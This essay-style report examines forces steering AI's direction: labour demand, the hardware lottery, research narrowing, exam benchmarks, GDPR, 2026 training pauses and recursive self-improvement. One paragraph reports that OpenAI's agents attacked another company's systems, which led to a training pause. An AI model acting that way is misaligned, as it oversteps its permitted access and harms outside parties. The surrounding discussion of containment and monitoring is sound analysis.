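Some of the evidence fits. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automated use dominated the API, where most of its business customers are, while people on the website collaborated with Claude in just over half of conversations. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that companies which adopt AI programming tools hire fewer early-career workers and look instead for experienced workers and those with advanced degrees. They do not lose more of their existing staff. Economic contractions in these occupations account for at least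 half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, so the effect of AI is smaller than headlines about young programmers suggest.

However, Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* summarizes Anthropic's finding that Claude assists people more than it replaces them in tasks from better-paid occupations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) also cites an experiment in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved workers time but had little visible effect on which tasks they did.

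The distinction also depends on whether one looks at the task or the job. An engineer who tells an agent to write all her tests has automated a task, but the agent has assisted her in her job. Anthropic is an extreme case, since few other firms have reorganized themselves so completely around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is new work of the kind Acemoglu hopes for. But the company was also giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff. These findings come from Anthropic's own researchers, who were describing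 their employer's product.

Acemoglu's argument may apply better to the companies that buy AI than to those that train it. A laboratory sells the same general model to a firm that wants to replace its call centre and to one that wants to help its lawyers. Taxes and wages influence which of these firms buys more, but they only indirectly affect what the laboratory builds.

### The hardware lottery and the narrowing of research

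Before AI had many customers, researchers' choice of which kind of AI to pursue depended partly on the computers available. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 paper of the same name. Her main example is deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from large amounts of data. Researchers had worked out many of its central ideas by the 1980s but lacked the computers to use them on a large scale until the 2010s.

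Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, but the chips also turned out to be very good at the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need. In 2012 a team at Google used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers at Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia trained one of the same size on three machines fitted with graphics chips. An approach that suited some other kind of chip would not have had this advantage, whatever its merits.

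Deep learning's success then attracted money for more chips, data and software suited to it, much as early naval orders had helped the light-water reactor. Researchers also had individual reasons to work on deep learning. In a 2011 model by Acemoglu, each researcher does best by working on the leading technology, even if they would all benefit from continued work on an alternative.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. They used categories and vocabulary to pick out the AI papers from 1.84 million posted up to August 2020. An algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, and they kept about 560 of these. By their main measures, research was diverse if papers were spread evenly over many topics and the topics had little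 to do with one another.

AI research became much more diverse after 2012 as researchers tried deep learning on one problem after another, but its diversity stopped rising around 2017 and by some measures began to fall. The field was still growing rapidly, and in the first half of 2020 AI accounted for a fifth of all new papers in the archive. Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendations and advertising, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. Papers with at least one author employed by a company received about twice as many citations as others, after allowing for age and subject.

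The evidence that companies caused the narrowing is weaker. When Klinger and his co-authors compared 188 individual organizations and adjusted for how much each published, companies were clearly narrower in only 5 of 18 versions of the test. Some of the narrowest institutions were famous American universities, though these also worked closely with companies. Because diversity is measured in relative terms, it can also fall while a neglected topic grows, for example if the topic becomes five times as large and the whole field ten times as large.

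Computer science as a whole has continued to converge since then. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. In computer science, the average difference between two papers shrank at a nearly steady rate, slowing slightly after 2021. It hardly changed in physics and mathematics. They attribute the convergence in computer science to the growth of deep learning and generative AI.

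Part of the convergence may come from papers adopting the same format. The share of computer science papers with a standard order of five sections rose from 25% to 55%, and stock phrases explained much of an apparent decline in variety among biomedical papers. The convergence figures also cover all of computer science, so they could change because AI had displaced other subjects, even if the variety of AI methods stayed the same.

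Google researchers introduced the transformer design in 2017 for translation, and others soon used it for text of every kind, then for images and protein structures. Engineers have since changed a great deal inside it. Some models activate only a small part of the network for each word, and many learn by trial and error to reason through a problem before answering. This looks like the later history of the petrol engine, which engineers improved for a century without replacing. There is therefore quite good evidence of path dependence in AI, but little that AI is locked into an inferior design, because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same investment.

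### One model, many fields

A narrow set of methods can still produce broad progress. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared two of the company's models on exams they had not been specifically trained for. The table shows the percentage of human test-takers each model outscored.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| American bar exam | about 10% | about 90% |
| Biology Olympiad semi-final | 31–33% | 99–100% |
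| Graduate admissions test, verbal | 63% | 99% |
| Graduate admissions test, writing | 54% | 54% |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5% | below 5% |

Eric Martínez (2024) later estimated GPT-4's bar exam result at below the 70th percentile, but the improvement was still large. Lawyers and biologists did not have to pay for separate inventions. Advances in aircraft and cotton machinery did not carry over in this way. A better gin, for example, did not improve the loom.

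GPT-4 hardly improved on some tests, including programming contests. That changed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 did better than 89% of competitors on Codeforces. It also outscored its predecessor in 54 of the 57 subjects in a broad test of knowledge, so training that worked best in mathematics and programming had benefits elsewhere. But people who compared an early version of o1 with its predecessor did not prefer o1 for some writing tasks.

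General models therefore weaken the claim that steered progress must stay narrow, at least for work that people can do at a screen. Progress on that work is still uneven. Koren and his colleagues describe AI as very good at some combinations of tasks and poor at others. Examinations make its progress look more even than it is because they test what is easy to write down and mark. None of these tests involved physical work, such as lifting a patient or rewiring a house.

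### Privacy law, pauses and new rules

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal data, provides the best evidence that a law has changed the direction of AI. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the inventions needed. Over the 2010s, inventors generally moved towards methods that need a lot of data. But after the regulation, applicants with more business in Europe filed more patents for methods that save data and fewer for methods that depend on it.

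Companies based in the European Union were responsible for most of this change. The regulation also seems to have reduced the total number of AI patents there and strengthened established firms, which can more easily afford to comply. It did not turn developers worldwide away from data. American and Chinese companies trained the large language models they released after 2021, when the patent data end, on enormous quantities of text. As with genetically modified crops, a rule in one region had a strong effect there and a much weaker one elsewhere.

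Developers themselves held back some work in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September the Associated Press reported a further pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved a model due for public release in October.

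So far the pauses look mainly like changes in timing. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run at the end of August and did not announce that it would build a different kind of AI. The pauses may still have affected the direction of development somewhat, because engineers who would have been making models more capable had to work on containing and monitoring them. A few weeks' delay is too short to show whether that work will continue.

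Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to "pace the frontier". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down alone. He also thinks its core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies have to warn investors about such dangers in a prospectus, so the wording may overstate them. But Vinge expected this competition, which puts any company that holds back alone at a disadvantage.

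Governments did more to change particular products. In July, China introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their humanlike agents. The European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, but it also banned AI-generated intimate images from December 2026. The Chinese rules and the EU ban affect what companies may offer. None of these measures is likely to have much effect on AI that writes code or does research.

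Public reaction could still become a stronger force. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts that AI will gradually take over without serious resistance from society. He expects people to respond to the AI they anticipate as well as the AI they have, and calls a sudden break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity". This is plausible, since opponents of supersonic flight stopped the American airliner before it had flown. He uses historical comparisons to suggest how a technology's path might change, but does not claim that they predict AI's future.

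### How AI redirects other research

AI can also influence the direction of other technologies by making some kinds of research easier than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

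To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how far the points spread in equal-sized batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, as if many people were working on the same problem separately. AI was most common where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference. Earlier decisions about what to measure therefore help determine what scientists study now.

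*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2004 to 2024. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers using other quantitative methods were not concentrated in this way.

Science as a whole has not necessarily narrowed by 4.63%, because AI papers made up only 0.75% of those Hao and colleagues studied, too few to change the total range of topics much. Bekkerman and colleagues found no narrowing in physics as a whole and, after removing 105 stock phrases, little in health and the life sciences. AI's own effect on scientists' careers is also uncertain. Hao and colleagues compared people in similar early positions, but accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

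The concentration may grow as more scientists use AI. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) warns that the range of questions will narrow if every researcher asks the same system what to study, but suggests that more capable systems could compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

In energy, AI seems to have helped the newer technologies more than the established ones. *Directed technological change and general purpose technologies* uses patents in electricity and transport to show that clean inventions have drawn on AI more than dirty ones, especially since 2010, and have benefited more from it. Electricity grids with many wind and solar plants need better forecasts and finer control, which AI can provide. If this makes clean research more profitable, more inventors will enter the field and adapt AI to it, making it more profitable still. AI could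 help a lagging technology escape lock-in this way, much as a temporary subsidy can. But it could also make oil drilling or petrol engines more efficient and prolong the lead of fossil fuels.

### Demand that feeds back into AI

Better AI programming tools can speed up AI research because researchers spend much of their time writing and testing code. An agent that a bank buys to maintain its software can also help a laboratory build the next agent. If buyers mostly wanted AI to read medical scans or make films, better products would do little to speed up AI research.

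Demand concentrated in programming could bring an explosion closer even if total spending on AI stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 for the loop in which AI improves AI depends partly on how much a gain in general ability speeds up AI research. A gain in programming should help an AI researcher more than an equal gain in law. If training AI to serve programmers raised the effect on AI research by about 70%, the loop would reach 1, the threshold for an explosion.

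Sales to programmers also pay for the chips and researchers needed for the next model. The laboratories are eager users of AI tools themselves. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, even in comparisons of the same person over time.

But code is only part of research. Suppose it accounts for half the value of the work and the elasticity of substitution between code and everything else is 0.5. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited free code would then double research output once, after which choosing and running experiments would limit it. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be only 35%. Concentrated demand could cause a lasting acceleration only if it led to AI doing those other tasks as well. The laboratories have a reason to pursue this, since they would be the first to profit, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest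 to check automatically.

The same concentration could delay growth in the rest of the economy. Engineers who build programming agents are not building robots for hospitals or planning power lines, and those sectors may become the weak links. The delay might be short if automated researchers could later work on those problems.

Demand may also move away from programming. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website, according to PPC Land, partly because an advertising campaign had attracted casual users. An industry that earned most of its money from companionship and entertainment would have less reason to train models for research. But a laboratory that expected to win the whole market with self-improving AI might still train such models at a loss, as long as its investors agreed.
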